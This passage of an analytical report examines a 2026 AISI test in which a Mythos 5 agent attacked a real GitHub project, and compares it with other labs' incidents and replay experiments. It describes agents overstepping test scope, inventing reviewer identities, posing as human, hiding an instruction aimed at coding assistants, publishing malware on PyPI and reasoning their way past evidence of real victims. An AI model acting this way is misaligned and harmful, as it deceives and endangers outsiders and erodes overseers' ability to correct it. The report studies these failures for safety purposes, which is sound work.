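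Clear rules might not have helped much, either. The Decoder reports on separate AISI tests in which every task had clear rules and a defined path to the solution. All five models still sometimes cheated, by taking shortcuts or doing things the rules explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, and Mythos Preview, which had the lowest rate of the five, in 7.8%. This cheating took place inside simulated environments and was very different from writing to strangers under false names. Without a comparison group that had no rules, the figures also don't show how much cheating the rules prevented. But since the models cheated even when the rules were clear, unclear instructions aren't the only reason models overreach in cyber tests.

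AISI says it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed the instruction missing from the prompt. It had expected the training to supply that rule. The missing instruction can explain the attack on myNetwork only if the training failed to supply it.

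## Why do others call it misalignment or loss of control?

AISI relied on alignment training to keep the agents away from strangers, and the training failed. People who call the July events misalignment base most of their case on that failure. They can accept that the test was too open and that the agents were only trying to get the flag, but they don't think this excuses a model that invented people and used them to argue down a correct warning.

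AISI moved towards this view in stages. In August, it called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". It said it had never before seen risks around autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, and had never seen a model aim social engineering at real people. But it also wrote of "potentially deceptive behaviours", and warned that it had seen only a small number of events under very specific conditions. The word "potentially" makes sense, because AISI didn't yet know whether the agent believed the developers were real, and it would be odd to call its behaviour deception if it thought they were fictional. In October, after follow-up experiments, AISI wrote that "failures of model alignment" had contributed to the incident.

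Early press coverage stressed that the agent had acted on its own initiative. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that it did so "all without human instruction". That phrase, like the "unprompted" headline, describes the agent's choice of victims more accurately than the hacking itself.

Among outside researchers, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research comes closest to the misalignment reading. He told Scientific American that people should take the behaviour "extremely seriously". He doubts that it is a quirk of one company's training, because similar behaviour has appeared at several companies. He adds that the labs have billions of dollars' worth of reasons to get rid of it and "still can't do it". This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because the labs also earn money from agents that persist at hard tasks, and persistence took the Mythos 5 agent from a blocked route to myNetwork.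 The labs may be struggling to remove the behaviour without losing that persistence. Apart from the missing monitoring, Hobbhahn calls AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice".

### Anthropic's verdict

In August, Anthropic talked mainly about the test. It told Axios that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely, and it told Scientific American that the field needed shared standards for building and securing test environments. By 23 October, it had studied the transcripts and was talking about the model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the creation of fake identities to pressure the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty".

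Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, sums up the behaviour as severe overreach and dishonesty. These are separate charges. Overreach means that the agent went where it had no permission to go, and dishonesty is about how it treated the people it met there. If the agent had submitted its code to myNetwork with a note saying "this is an attack payload for a security exercise", it would have been just as far out of scope, but it wouldn't have lied to anyone. (It also wouldn't have got the code merged.)

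XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic considers the case about as serious as an earlier one, in which Mythos 5 was working on a different CTF and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. Anthropic thought that the agent in AISI's test had strayed somewhat less from its task, because it tried the permitted methods first. The agent's dishonesty towards the maintainer is probably why Anthropic still considers the two cases about equally serious.

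Anthropic's description of its own model as severely dishonest deserves some credence, especially since it could have taken the easier line of blaming only the open internet connection, the missing classifiers and the faulty prompts. But the admission was less damaging in October than it would have been in August, because by October Anthropic had newer models that misbehaved far less in follow-up tests. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training might be one reason for the improvement, which fits well with the view that something was wrong with Mythos 5's training.

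### The argument

AISI didn't ask the model to deceive anyone, and Claude's constitution rules out nearly all lying. Defenders of the task-driven reading reply that AISI's prompt didn't forbid deception either, and that attackers routinely lie. But the constitution's standard is supposed to hold without a reminder in every prompt. If it gives way as soon as a lie would help with a task, it protects people only when nobody has anything to gain by deceiving them.

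The people the agent deceived were also outside the exercise. The agent called them "personas", but this was a guess. If it was 90% sure, it was accepting a one in ten chance of pushing malware onto a stranger's computer and the computers of everyone who used the stranger's program. A demolition crew that is 90% sure a building is empty checks inside before setting off the charges. The agent did look into the developers, but it only came back with their email addresses. When Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the situation in simulation, they found that Mythos 5 often attacked without considering whether it might do harm.

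Until Demir's warning, one could put the attack down to confusion. But Demir had read the code, understood what it did and objected in public, and the agent treated his objection as one more obstacle to getting the flag. It invented a reviewer to give a second opinion, rewrote the history of its code changes and passed off the malware as an honest mistake.

The task-driven reading explains the cover-up well, as a way to get the code merged. People who call it misalignment can accept this explanation and still find the behavior alarming. If the agent hid what it did only because someone was blocking its goal, we should expect it to do the same when someone else gets in the way. People can correct an AI system only if their objections affect what it does and the record of its actions stays accurate, and the agent worked against both.

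This argument is limited because the published accounts don't describe the agent hiding anything from AISI, and a model that hides things from its supervisors would be a much worse finding. The agent wrote out its plans, including the plan to delay the fake reviewer's comment, in reasoning that AISI could read afterwards. It used Tor to get round GitHub's restrictions, and its use of Tor exposed it.

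Finally, an aligned agent would have stopped or asked. This agent may not have been able to ask, since these agents worked alone and the accounts mention no operator to answer questions. But it could have stopped at any time and left a note saying that the permitted routes had failed and that the prompt seemed to rule out the intended one. The note would have been true, and it would have told AISI about the mistake in the prompt. The prompt did tell agents not to give up if their first approach failed, but this agent had already gone well beyond its first approach when it invented reviewers.

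A current model can recognise that such an attack is out of scope and decide against it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of AISI's later simulated challenges, Opus 5, another Anthropic model, considered taking over a GitHub repository but decided not to, writing that this was "categorically out of scope and not something I will do". Opus 5 did attack in some other simulations, so this example doesn't show that such restraint is reliable.

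### Misalignment without a separate goal

AISI's definition of alignment includes respecting limits, so the agent could have been misaligned even if, as those who reject the label usually argue, it pursued only the goal AISI had set. Scientific American similarly writes that agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage". The penetration tester who broke into the software firm also ignored his limits, though he cared only about doing the bank's job.

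Anthropic was already treating task-driven overreach as a matter of alignment before AISI ran the tests. In the alignment part of the Mythos 5 system card, the report of a developer's own testing that is published with a new model, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. That is a fair description of task-driven overreach. Anthropic also reported results from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model rather than what it writes, which indicated that Mythos 5 was aware that such actions were transgressive while it was taking them.

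This finding comes from Anthropic's own testing and can't show what went on inside the model in July, but it makes it less plausible that Mythos 5 had never learned that such things are wrong. The card also rated the model's behaviour as roughly level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of every other earlier Claude model. Mythos 5 therefore looked like one of the better-behaved models available, and AISI had some reason to expect it to leave third parties alone. A model can apparently earn a good overall rating and still behave very badly in a few long, difficult runs.

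Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that a model could come to behave like this without a goal of its own, because training may have favoured models that reach convenient conclusions. Developers train agents partly by setting them tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Suppose that in one attempt the model decides, on poor grounds, that a doubtful shortcut is allowed, takes it and succeeds. In another attempt it checks, finds that the shortcut isn't allowed, and fails the task. The reward then strengthens whatever produced the successful attempt, including the habit of deciding that things are allowed. The model gets worse at noticing reasons to stop, without acquiring a new goal. For Mythos 5, this remains a hypothesis.

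A more serious objection is that the definition is too wide. If misalignment covers every failure to act as intended, a model that misreads a date is misaligned, and the word is no longer very informative. The term would be more useful if it applied only to a model that could have recognised a limit and could have kept to it, but didn't. In the myNetwork attack, the agent clearly could have kept to the limit and didn't. Whether it could have recognised the limit depends on what it had reason to believe about the people it was writing to.

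The lack of a separate goal does help predict what such a model will do next. A model with secret aims might cause trouble during any task, whereas one that merely pursues its task too hard should cause trouble mostly when the task is difficult and somebody is in the way. Testers therefore know better where to look for the problem, but difficult tasks are also the ones people most want agents to do.

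### Was it a loss of control?

Fewer people explicitly call the incidents "loss of control", which is a separate claim from misalignment. AISI didn't use the phrase in its August announcement. Scientific American came closer when it wrote that the incidents expose "a growing problem of control", meaning that agents' ability to pursue goals is improving faster than people's ability to supervise them.

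Several facts count against calling this misalignment or loss of control. No agent escaped the sandbox, AISI had opened the internet connection itself, and it ended every run within about an hour of the alert. Nobody reports that an agent resisted. Willison describes AISI as having "accidentally attacked other companies", which implies that AISI acted and the agents were something like its equipment.

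However, the quick shutdown is weaker evidence of control than it seems. AISI ended the runs by shutting down its own machines, which doesn't require an agent's cooperation. The main run may not have needed shutting down if the agent had already reached its token limit. So the July events show that AISI could shut down its machines, but not how these agents would respond to an order to stop. The shutdown also didn't remove what the agents had already put on the internet. AISI needed GitHub's help to clean that up, and it couldn't take back the files that the main agent had sent.

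The case for the label rests on the three days before the alert. From 25 July, agents were deceiving people, using accounts they had no right to use and running code on other people's machines, and nobody with authority over them knew. AISI then found out partly by luck. Its general security monitoring picked up the main agent's Tor traffic, and the agent was using Tor because of GitHub's sign-up checks. In some runs, agents found ready-made accounts that others had left behind. If the main agent had found one, it might not have needed Tor, and AISI might have taken much longer to find out.

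Ciaran Martin, the former cyber security chief, blames the lack of monitoring, telling Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* makes a related argument about the earlier model. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during that monitored use. The paper concludes that tests before release are still necessary but can't be the main means of control, and that developers should rely more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them live and regularly renewing their permissions. AISI's main run supports the concern that a 24-hour review is too short, since the run itself lasted 34.5 hours.

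Live monitoring may not be enough, though, because faulty reasoning like Mythos 5's can make an attack look justified to a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this would amount to a loss of oversight.

"Loss of oversight" is probably a better name than "loss of control" for what happened in July. AISI could have stopped the agents at any moment, but for three days it didn't know there was anything to stop. The distinction is real, but it wouldn't have protected the users of myNetwork. If the maintainer had merged the code before the alert, users would have been installing malware while AISI still had full control of the agent.

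### Sorting the actions

This section has mostly discussed one agent so far, but AISI catalogued 19 actions, and the two readings disagree about only some of them. The table sorts six of them by three criteria: whether the agent meant the action to serve the task, whether the action was in scope, and whether the agent deceived or tried to deceive someone outside the exercise. The first criterion is based on what the agent expected, because the main attack couldn't have brought it closer to the flag.

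| Action | Model | Meant to serve the task? | In scope? | Deception of an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious change to myNetwork, defended by an invented reviewer | Mythos 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Instruction to AI coding assistants, hidden in a bug report | Mythos 5 | Yes | No | Yes, by hiding the text from readers |
| Appeal against an account suspension, posing as a human | Mythos 5 | Indirectly | No | Yes |
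| Accounts and instructions left for other agents | Mythos 5 | Partly | No | No |
| Use of another agent's GitHub token to look for a way into the range | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | No | No person |
| Attack code on a server open to the public internet | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | No | No |

Every row has the same entry in the scope column because AISI catalogued only out-of-scope actions. All six are therefore failures to some degree under AISI's definition of alignment, and we can't use that definition to identify the worrying ones.

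The task column is also nearly uniform, as we would expect if the behaviour was task-driven. The exception is the material left for other agents. An agent that cares only about its own flag has little to gain from helping another run unless it expects help in return. One agent may have expected this, since it publicly offered to collaborate. Of the behaviours in the table, leaving this material comes closest to going beyond the assigned task, but the agent was still helping others with the same challenge and deceived nobody.

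Whether one calls GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior misalignment or overreach, the causes and the remedy are much the same, because its agent was still targeting the range and deceived no person. Opening a server full of attack code to the public was careless. A prompt that clearly ruled out outside accounts and services might well have prevented both actions.

The hidden instruction is harder to classify. The agent aimed it at software, but the assistants belonged to developers who hadn't agreed to a test, and the agent hid the text from them. If the developers had been part of the exercise, the instruction would have been unobjectionable.

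The appeal to GitHub did the least harm of the three deceptions, but it may be the most informative about how Mythos 5 would behave in other jobs. Lies told while hacking may not predict behavior in ordinary work, but recovering a suspended account is a routine task. An agent that manages a company's advertising, for example, could easily be locked out of an account and could likewise claim to be human to get back in. The appeal is weak evidence on its own, because it is only one case and the agent was still in the middle of a hacking task.

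The two readings differ most over the invented reviewer. On the task-driven reading, the agent used a normal technique on the wrong people because it had mistaken them for part of the range. On the misalignment reading, it lied to a person who had caught it doing something harmful. The agent's actions are the same in both, and only its beliefs about who it was writing to differ. It was playing a part if it had good grounds for thinking that Demir and the maintainer were characters in an exercise, but lying to them if it had reason to know better.

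## Did Mythos 5 understand that its targets were real people?

If Mythos 5 had good reason to think everyone around it was simulated, it made a mistake in July. It has a worse fault if it would have gone ahead either way, because better information wouldn't have stopped it. Similarly, suppose an actor fires what he takes for a prop gun and wounds someone. The film set needs better procedures if the armourer had just checked the gun and told him it was empty, but if he had heard someone shout that it was loaded, we would want to keep guns away from him altogether.

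AISI couldn't tell in August which case this was, Axios reported. In October, AISI and Anthropic both published experiments on the question. Nobody can read a model's beliefs directly, so the researchers looked at what Mythos 5 wrote while it worked, what it answered when they asked, and whether new information changed what it did. These three kinds of evidence usually roughly agree in people, but they disagreed in Mythos 5.

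### What the agent wrote in July

The July transcript contains evidence for both answers. iTnews reports that the agent at one point described GitHub as real but went on treating the developers as part of the scenario, calling them personas. These views could be consistent, since a test designer could open accounts on the real GitHub for an invented developer. But believing this would only partly excuse the agent, because the sign-up checks it dodged would still be real, as would anyone else who installed the software.

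The agent also recorded its guess as fact in its own notes. A model can take in only so much text at once, so in a long run it periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary, a process developers call compaction. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reproduces a chart by Anthropic in which the attack runs over nine such cycles. AISI has published one of the summaries with the sensitive details removed. The agent had found a file called CLAUDE.md in the project, which holds instructions for the coding assistant Claude Code, and the summary recorded that the maintainer "is a Claude Code AI agent". It also used the words "personas" and "sim". After a compaction, the model no longer has most of the evidence and relies on its own note, which reads like something it has already established.

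What Mythos 5 writes on this subject isn't very reliable anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues quote its reasoning from two of AISI's later simulated challenges. In one, it took GitHub's security certificate, which proves a website's identity, as conclusive evidence that it had reached the real GitHub. In the other, it decided that the certificate was fake along with everything else. It announced both conclusions in capital letters. (The second was correct.)

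In July, Anthropic said that in some of its own test incidents, Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. It withdrew this in September, writing that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed.

### AISI's edited summaries

If the agent attacked because it thought the developers were simulated, it should stop once it learns that they are real. AISI tested this by adding that information to the compaction summary, where the model would treat it as something it had learned earlier.

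The researchers started from the point where the agent had posted the bug report with the hidden instruction and was about to submit its malicious pull request. They first replaced the misleading words in the summary, so that "personas" became "people". Then they added up to 16 further edits, each making it clearer that the developers were real or had nothing to do with the test. They wrote some of these in response to Mythos 5's arguments, for example by removing a detail it had cited as evidence of a simulation.

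With all 16 edits in place, the summary was clear. According to it, one developer's account long predated the exercise, and the agent had found it through a coincidental keyword match. The developers were not authorised targets, and the attack would land "on real people, with real-world consequences". The summary also included a note that nothing in the range installed the project's releases, so the attack wouldn't reach the flag.

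In some runs, the researchers let Mythos 5 resume the task from there for up to 50 turns. It had no internet access, and a simulator made up the results of its commands, drawing on the original transcript where it could. They ran the resumed task 25 times at each of nine levels of editing, from no edits to 16. In other runs, they instead asked the model directly at that point about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

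After about four edits, on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But its behaviour didn't change. With 16 edits, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs when it wasn't asked, though with that many runs the true rate could still be a little under 90%.

AISI counted a run as an attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer, so some of the 25 may have involved only preparation. Opus 5 classified the runs because there were far too many for people to read closely.

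Constantin opens her article by claiming that Mythos 5 kept attacking the project "even after it was told its targets were real". It did so in the replays, which did not involve a real project. In the published accounts of the July tests, the closest thing to such a message is Demir's warning, but that was about the code.

The researchers then kept the 16 edits and added a section to the summary with the words "DO NOT ATTACK" in its heading. In it, they described the developers as real third parties and told the model to leave them alone and undo whatever it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

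The section forbidding the attack cut the rate from 100% to 12%, so the summary did influence the model. AISI is still alarmed by the three runs in which the attack went ahead, and understandably so. An agent that attacks a stranger 12% of the time after its own notes forbid it shouldn't be left alone with a computer. One of the 16 earlier edits had already put the developers outside the authorised targets, and it hadn't helped. Mythos 5 mostly stopped when told to, but it didn't work out from the facts that it should stop, which AISI had relied on it to do in July.

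Järviniemi and colleagues note that a tester would normally put such an order in the prompt rather than in a summary, and that the model might give it more weight there. That may be so, but Mythos 5 ignored such a prohibition in most of the July runs with the faulty prompt.

A stronger objection to the experiment is that the summary was still a plan of attack, even with every edit in place. Its ranked list of next steps included the malicious pull request, followed by a note that it wouldn't reach the flag. Models tend to follow to-do lists they find in their own notes, so in some of the runs the model may have been following confused notes more than deciding to harm someone.

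This makes "25 out of 25" only somewhat less damning than it sounds. In one of the three runs with the "DO NOT ATTACK" section, Mythos 5 noticed that parts of the summary contradicted each other, then worked out how to disguise its payload. When notes call for an action but also indicate that it could harm people, that conflict should be resolved before anyone acts.

### Bad reasons for a convenient conclusion

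AISI also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real. The researchers identified 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid. The most common relied on the CLAUDE.md file and appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers. The model argued that a small hobby project with such a file must be bait that the test designers had planted for an attacker who knows how to trick AI agents, or that the maintainer must be an AI.

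The inference fails because plenty of human programmers also use Claude Code and keep a CLAUDE.md file for the same purpose. The file is evidence that the maintainer was planted only if planted accounts are more likely to have one than real people are. If half of human hobby programmers and half of planted accounts had one, finding it should not change the agent's estimate of whether the maintainer was real. The real proportions are unknown, but they would have to be very different for the file to settle the question.

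Another reason was that the project's subject matched the theme of the exercise. But the agent had found the project by searching GitHub for that theme, so any result was bound to match. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date as well. The machines' clocks showed 2026, which it took for an invented future. That mistake is at least understandable, since a model's training data ends some time before the model is used.

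No evidence could have counted against some of Mythos 5's reasons for thinking it was in a simulation. In about 1% of answers, it pointed out that GitHub and other sources all agreed on the date and took this as a sign of a very good simulation, but it would presumably have taken disagreement as a sign of a simulation too.

In 17% of answers, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer must be fictional because a responsible test designer would never send an agent to attack a real stranger. The premise is right, but it should have led the model to doubt that attacking the maintainer was part of the test. Instead, the model used it to argue that the attack was harmless. AISI calls this circular because it assumes that the attack was part of the exercise in order to show that the victim was part of it too.

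AISI makes the same complaint about the arguments that the exercise must have a solution and that every other route was blocked. This is a little harsh, because if every permitted route has failed, it's reasonable to think the remaining one is more likely to be the solution. The agent overlooked the chance that the prompt was faulty, but it still had some reason to investigate the GitHub route. Its argument was a poor reason to send malware through that route.

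### Motivated reasoning

Mythos 5's invalid justifications matter because they seem to reflect more than poor reasoning ability. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, and that all the invalid ones they found supported the same conclusion. They think this points to motivated reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the current plan to continue. Anthropic found the same thing in its own incidents and calls it biased reasoning.

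When we say a person is engaged in motivated reasoning, we imagine a wish behind it. For example, someone who has fallen in love with a house reads the surveyor's report and decides that every crack is cosmetic. For a model, the term means only that what it concludes depends partly on what the conclusion would allow it to do, whether or not the model wishes for anything.

One bad argument isn't enough to show that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased. Careless reasoning also produces mistakes, but if Mythos 5 had only been careless, some of its mistakes should have made the maintainer look real. AISI found none that clearly did. The count may be somewhat skewed, because the maintainer was real and a reviewer is less likely to catch a bad argument when its conclusion is true, but it's hard to believe that this explains the whole pattern.

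The better evidence is how Mythos 5's answers changed during the attack. The researchers took 25 runs in which its summary contained all 16 edits, and questioned it after every turn. The longer the attack had gone on, the more often Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help it get the flag. Its answers also contained more and more of the invalid justifications.

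Mythos 5 became more convinced of a link between the maintainer and the test even though the evidence, on the whole, increasingly counted against one. To check whether the evidence supported a link, AISI had Opus 5 judge the results of Mythos 5's commands without seeing its reasoning. The results counted against a link in 18 of the 25 runs, for neither side in six, and in favour in one. Mythos 5's belief in a link seems to have been at least as much a result of the attack as a cause of it.

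This isn't conclusive, because it depends on one model's judgement of what another model saw. But it fits badly with an honest misunderstanding that nobody had corrected, since AISI had corrected the misunderstanding at the start of each of these runs and Mythos 5 drifted back to it.

AISI also told models to investigate whether the maintainer was real before answering. Mythos 5 concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models mostly concluded that the maintainer was real. This is less bad than it sounds, because the investigation took place inside a simulation and it's unclear what a careful investigator should have concluded.

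### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic ran its own experiments on the same transcript, restarting Mythos 5 from different points without real internet access. In some replays, it edited what the model had written or seen. Anthropic tried edits both before and after the attack began, whereas AISI made its edits only after.

Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays started from early points in the transcript. When Anthropic edited Mythos 5's earlier reasoning to include the thought that its actions might harm real people, the model began the attack in only 13%.

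Mythos 5 rarely stopped once the attack was under way. In replays from the middle or late part of the attack, it stopped 2% of the time on its own and 5% of the time when Anthropic edited the transcript to show that the developers were real. Radar Digital adds that some of the information in these edits also indicated that the approach was wrong.

The two sets of results fit together quite well:

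| Experiment | Starting point | What the researchers added | Runs in which Mythos 5 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before the attack | Nothing | 83% |
| Anthropic | Before the attack | A thought that real people might come to harm | 13% |
| Anthropic | During the attack | Nothing | 98% |
| Anthropic | During the attack | Signs that the developers were real | 95% |
| AISI | During the attack | 16 edits showing that the developers were real and out of scope | 100% |
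| AISI | During the attack | The same edits and a "DO NOT ATTACK" section | 12% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the two teams used different edits and each decided for itself what counted as an attack. They also weren't fully independent, since they shared transcripts and discussed their findings as they went. The pattern is still fairly clear. A reminder that people might come to harm prevents most attacks if it comes beforehand. Once an attack is under way, facts about the victims have almost no effect, though a direct order still usually stops it.

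Anthropic tentatively explains this as a kind of "momentum", which may come from how language models work. A model writes whatever plausibly follows from the text so far, and by the middle of the attack that text consists largely of its own false identities and plans for getting the code merged. The most natural continuation is more of the same. This mechanism is only a guess, but it would explain why one sentence about harm has a large effect at the beginning and little effect later on.

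The 83% figure comes from replays that began partway through the one run out of 43 in which Mythos 5 attacked myNetwork, with the agent's earlier work already available to it. It shows that the attack was not a fluke from that point on, but it doesn't mean that Mythos 5 attacks strangers in 83% of such tests.

### How much could the simulation have changed?

All these experiments took place in simulations, to avoid repeating the attack on a real maintainer. If Mythos 5 sensed this, it could have gone ahead for the good reason that attacking a simulated person hurts no one. The results would then make it look worse than it is.

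Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 9% of runs replaying the July attack, Mythos 5 considered whether the results of its commands were simulated. They concluded that the simulation probably didn't affect their main findings.

The 9% is only limited reassurance, because it counts only what the model wrote down. In AISI's larger set of simulated challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in 2% of runs. When researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it named alignment as at least part of the purpose in 45%. The question may have prompted that answer, so Mythos 5 may not have known all along, but the result does show that a model can often work out something about its situation that never appears in its reasoning.

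The direct questions address this worry better. With enough edits in its summary, Mythos 5 said that the attack would harm a real person. If it had decided that everything was simulated, it should have said that nobody would get hurt. It may have been playing along with what it took to be a simulation when it answered, and nothing in the published results rules this out. The July attack is also evidence, because Mythos 5 did the same thing on the real internet, to a real maintainer. It may have thought that this was a simulation too, but if so, that suspicion does not protect real people.

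Anthropic acknowledges similar limits. In its longer replays, a Claude model simulated the command results, which may not have matched the original environment closely. Anthropic also relied on automated classifiers that it couldn't fully check by hand. Both investigations covered only cybersecurity tasks, so they don't show whether Mythos 5 reasons this way on other kinds of tasks.

### Error, indifference or something in between

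Mythos 5 could plausibly have started the attack because it sincerely mistook its targets for fictional people. Almost everything in a capture-the-flag exercise is fictional, the permitted routes had failed, and the developers were described as personas in the agent's own notes. But if that mistake had also caused the rest of the attack, correcting it should have ended the attack. Mythos 5 continued after AISI removed the word "personas" and added 16 corrections.

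Perhaps Mythos 5 didn't care, and AISI's findings give this some support. Across the models AISI tested, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit thought about harm, and Mythos 5 often attacked without one. It could also dismiss such thoughts quickly. While planning to plant an instruction in a public discussion, it noted that a real user was taking part and that it should be careful, but then decided that the whole thing was "presumably staged".

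But an indifferent agent wouldn't have changed its behaviour so much when Anthropic added a thought about harm before the attack, or needed to keep persuading itself that the maintainer was simulated. And an agent that cared only about the flag should have dropped the plan when AISI told it, in one edit, that the plan wouldn't reach the flag. Mythos 5's reasoning during the attack was therefore bad for the task as well as for bystanders.

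Järviniemi and colleagues suggest another explanation for the gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions. Its alignment training may have carried over well to answering questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. Similarly, doctors who know why hand-washing matters sometimes skip it on a busy ward. A direct question can raise the issue of harm, while nothing in the middle of a hacking task does. This would also explain Anthropic's early replays, in which the added thought raised the issue as a question would. It doesn't explain why the same reminder failed later, or why the model's answers got worse as the attack went on.

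Motivated reasoning explains both of those better. Before the attack, the agent has no plan to protect, so it considers a thought about harm on its merits. Once it has opened accounts and posted a trap, the same thought conflicts with its plan, and it finds a reason to set the thought aside. Anthropic's "momentum" explanation predicts much the same behavior, except that the model would have gone ahead anyway and its reasons would mostly have made no difference. The published experiments can't really distinguish between these two explanations. In Anthropic's PyPI case, too, making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did until the evidence was unambiguous.

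Whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real people depends on what "understood" means. It could recognise real people as real when someone gave it the facts and asked, but during an attack this recognition had almost no effect on what it did. An honest mistake may therefore excuse the agent's first interest in myNetwork, but it is a much weaker excuse for what the agent did over the next day and a half.

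Anthropic's September assessment of its own incidents found no single cause for the biased reasoning, and it gives only mixed support to the idea that training rewarded convenient conclusions. The company did find such reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training. If the rewards were directly encouraging the bias, one would expect its rate to rise as that training went on, but it didn't. Adding more alignment exercises at that stage reduced the bias in a separate test, so developers may be able to weaken it without knowing its cause.

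## How does this case compare with other test incidents of 2026?

Agents attacked real outsiders in several other tests in 2026. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) groups the July case with incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, where testers had also prompted the models only to complete a cyber evaluation. If the conditions explain the July attack, models under similar conditions should have misbehaved in similar ways, and better information should have stopped them.

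### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises. The same outside partner, which the news site Forkast identifies as Irregular, built all four exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it available. The prompts also didn't say which systems were in scope. In each run, a single agent worked for between 10 and 34 hours.

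Anthropic is most worried by the case in which Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI. The agent's task was to break into a fictional company. It read in a document that someone there regularly installed a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI, so it decided to register a package under that name, add credential-stealing code, and wait for the company to install it. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution. If so, the plan was fine, and the agent went wrong by carrying it out on the real PyPI.

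The agent needed an email address to register with PyPI, and getting one took up most of the run. It tried many email providers and looked for a phone number to sign up with. It also looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number and tried to use credentials for online payment processors. Eventually it found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked, and it published three versions of the malicious package. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to get into the firm's live database.

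In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company because its name was nearly identical to the fictional target's. Each time, it had spent most of the run on the intended target without finding the flag, and then searched more widely. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted a user's account.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target partway through when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The agent searched for it and reached the internet. After a long series of tests, it concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It assumed some neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets and broke into one. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

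In the fourth case, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but the command didn't work because of another configuration mistake. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

In three of the four cases, the agent misbehaved after it had lost its target or failed to get anything from it, as the main agent did at AISI. The exception is the PyPI case, where the agent settled on the malicious package after about 70 of its 1,881 actions, long before it could have run out of other ideas.

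### How Anthropic's view changed

On 30 July, before it had found the fourth incident, Anthropic described the first three as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By 9 September, Anthropic was calling the models' behaviour misaligned, and it admitted that in July it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs.

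In July, Anthropic believed Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake, because it kept writing that the internet was simulated. To check these statements, the researchers later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the agent's commands one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probably real. During the incident, the agent had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

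That comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies hadn't seen the prompt, which said there was no internet access, and anyone who trusts that statement has good reason to think a realistic website is fake. The change in the agent's answers over time is harder to excuse. When the researchers paused the transcript and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it said they might in up to 88% of answers shortly after it had committed to the plan, but almost never by the time it published the package. AISI later found the same change in its replays of the myNetwork attack.

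Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers told it that its operators wouldn't read the answer (27% of cases, compared with 13%). Anthropic calls this a small effect. It also used interpretability tools and found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down, but it considers these inconclusive. It found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

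Anthropic changed its view of whether the models had respected limits, but changed its view of their goals much less. In September it still found no goal beyond the assigned task, and still believed the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been sealed off. AISI's view changed in the same way between August and October. Järviniemi and colleagues now advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, which is roughly the opposite of what Anthropic did in July.

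### What happened when the models had better information

Anthropic replayed the first three incidents with edited evidence, as it later did with AISI's transcript. The three models responded quite differently.

The researchers reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to the PyPI plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. It abandoned the plan only when a line in the output stated explicitly that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. In those reruns it never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to upload it, which it arguably should have done from the start.

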